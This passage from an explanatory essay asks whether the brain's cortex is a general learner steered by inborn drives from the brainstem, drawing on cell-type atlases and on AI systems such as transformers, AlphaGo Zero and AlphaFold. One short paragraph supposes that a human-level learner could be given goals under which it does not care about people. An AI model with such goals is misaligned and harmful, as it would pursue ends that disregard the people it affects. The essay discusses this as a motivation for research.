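Cannell's figure of 99.999 percent has a related problem, because the amount of information doesn't show how much each piece of it matters. In a camera with 10 megabytes of built-in software and a terabyte of photographs, the photographs make up 99.999 percent of the data, but the software still determines what kind of pictures the camera can take.

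The calculation shows that the genome can't list every synapse in a human brain, but neither side believes that it does. The calculation doesn't show how much skill the wiring rules contain.

### Learning, steering and where motives come from

Byrnes's position is between a universal learner and a mind full of modules. *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem contains many specific inherited instructions, such as to get goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

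A general learner in the cortex could get its goals from rewards set by the brainstem, which answers the objection that it would have nothing to aim at. A squirrel's cortex and a person's might learn in much the same way, but a squirrel's brainstem could reward burying nuts, while a person's could reward gaining the respect of others. Similarly, one AI learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on which game it plays and what it is rewarded for.

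It also explains why a mouse needs two visual systems. If evolution favours mice that run from hawks, genes can connect a simpler inherited detector, such as the one in the superior colliculus, to an escape circuit. The visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise a hawk too, but the neurons that come to represent it will differ from mouse to mouse, so genes can't connect them to the circuit in advance.

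Some of the best evidence for the division comes from catalogues of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases of the whole mouse brain. The greatest variety of cell types turned out to be in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although one neuroscientist had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat a smaller set. Chen and Macosko suggest that a learning system grows by adding copies of the same cell types, whereas each inherited behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order without interfering with breathing.

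Cell types are an imperfect measure of inherited knowledge. In the experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues, all the skill was in the connection strengths. Two patches of cortex with identical cell types could therefore differ in what they do at birth.

Byrnes also compares how much of the brain's volume the telencephalon, a region that roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, takes up in different species. Its share is 87 percent in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees and 77 percent in some parrots, but only 51 percent in chickens and 22 percent in frogs. He concludes that flexible behaviour requires a very large learning subsystem. That subsystem apparently doesn't have to be a neocortex, since parrots lack one.

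If Byrnes is right, all human motives begin in the steering subsystem, including curiosity, compassion and a sense of fairness. Nobody has an inborn circuit for getting out of debt, for example, but a person learns what debt is, and the idea becomes unpleasant through its links with inborn drives, perhaps the drives to avoid hunger or the contempt of others.

Hawkins also separates a learning cortex from an older brain that supplies drives, but he identifies "us" with the cortex and describes us as trapped in a body that the old brain largely controls. Byrnes argues that this contradicts Hawkins's own claim that the cortex's model of the world has no goals or values, because a model without goals couldn't hope for a better future or resent the brainstem. In Byrnes's view, the wish to understand the universe and the wish for cake both depend on circuits outside the cortex.

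This is well supported for simple drives. Chen and Macosko list experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch or nausea. The evidence is patchy for complex motives. Doctors have reported that stimulating deep parts of the human brain brought on despair, shame or unusual generosity, but there are few cases, and the current can also affect fibres passing through the stimulated area. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the brain implements altruism.

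He cares about this because, if ability and motives come from different parts of the brain, an engineer could copy the learning part and attach a different set of goals. The resulting machine might be as capable as a person without caring about people at all.

### What AI adds

All these writers treat AI as separate evidence. Zhu had expected recognising images, producing speech and playing Go to each require its own complicated machinery. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, then succeeded at all three with the same general method. In the 2026 revision of his post, Byrnes points to the transformer, a network design that can generate text, images, music or control signals for robots, depending on its training data.

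The same design works in biology. In 2021 Alexander Rives and colleagues described a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of 250 million protein sequences. The training data didn't include the proteins' shapes, but the model's internal signals came to contain information about their structure.

These systems support the last step of the argument without relying on evidence from the cortex, by showing that a fairly simple learner can acquire many abilities that people think of as intelligent. They don't show that the cortex is such a learner. Zhu argues more modestly that because general learners evidently exist, the cortex is more likely to be one.

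An example with invented numbers shows the limit of that reasoning. Suppose that in 2010 someone gave a 50 percent chance that some simple method could learn many unrelated skills, and a 60 percent chance that the cortex used one if such methods existed. Their confidence in a general-purpose cortex was then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent. Once AI research had shown that such methods exist, their confidence should have risen to 60 percent. More success in AI would not raise it further; only evidence about brains, or evidence that AI systems work as brains do, would.

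Specialised parts have also contributed a lot to AI. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, combined a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The full program had a rating of 5,185, while the network alone had a rating of 3,055. By the usual rating formula, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion 5–0, so the general learner accounted for much of the program's strength.

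The 2021 version of DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein shapes with a network that included parts designed for three-dimensional geometry. Its 2024 successor dropped some of these parts and still improved, so specialised parts that help at one stage may become unnecessary later. Many networks for images also have a built-in advantage, a convolutional design that applies the same detector at every position because an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

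In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), the neurobiologist Michael Stryker objects to comparing brains with language models. He calls it naive to imagine that brains' specialised areas, which hold "the frozen wisdom of evolution", would emerge from correlations among words. Yet the same report says that language models match or exceed people on a wide range of language tasks, so they can evidently do a great deal without evolved areas. Part of the explanation may be that people wrote the text that the models learn from. The models therefore get the products of evolved brains second-hand, while a baby has no such body of text to learn from.

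Machines also need far more data than people. Zador calculated in 2019 that one system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child asking one question a second would need almost four months without sleep to hear as many answers. In the workshop report, he adds that children pick up language and concepts from a handful of examples, while large language models need nearly the whole internet. People and machines may therefore reach similar abilities with different learning rules or very different starting biases.
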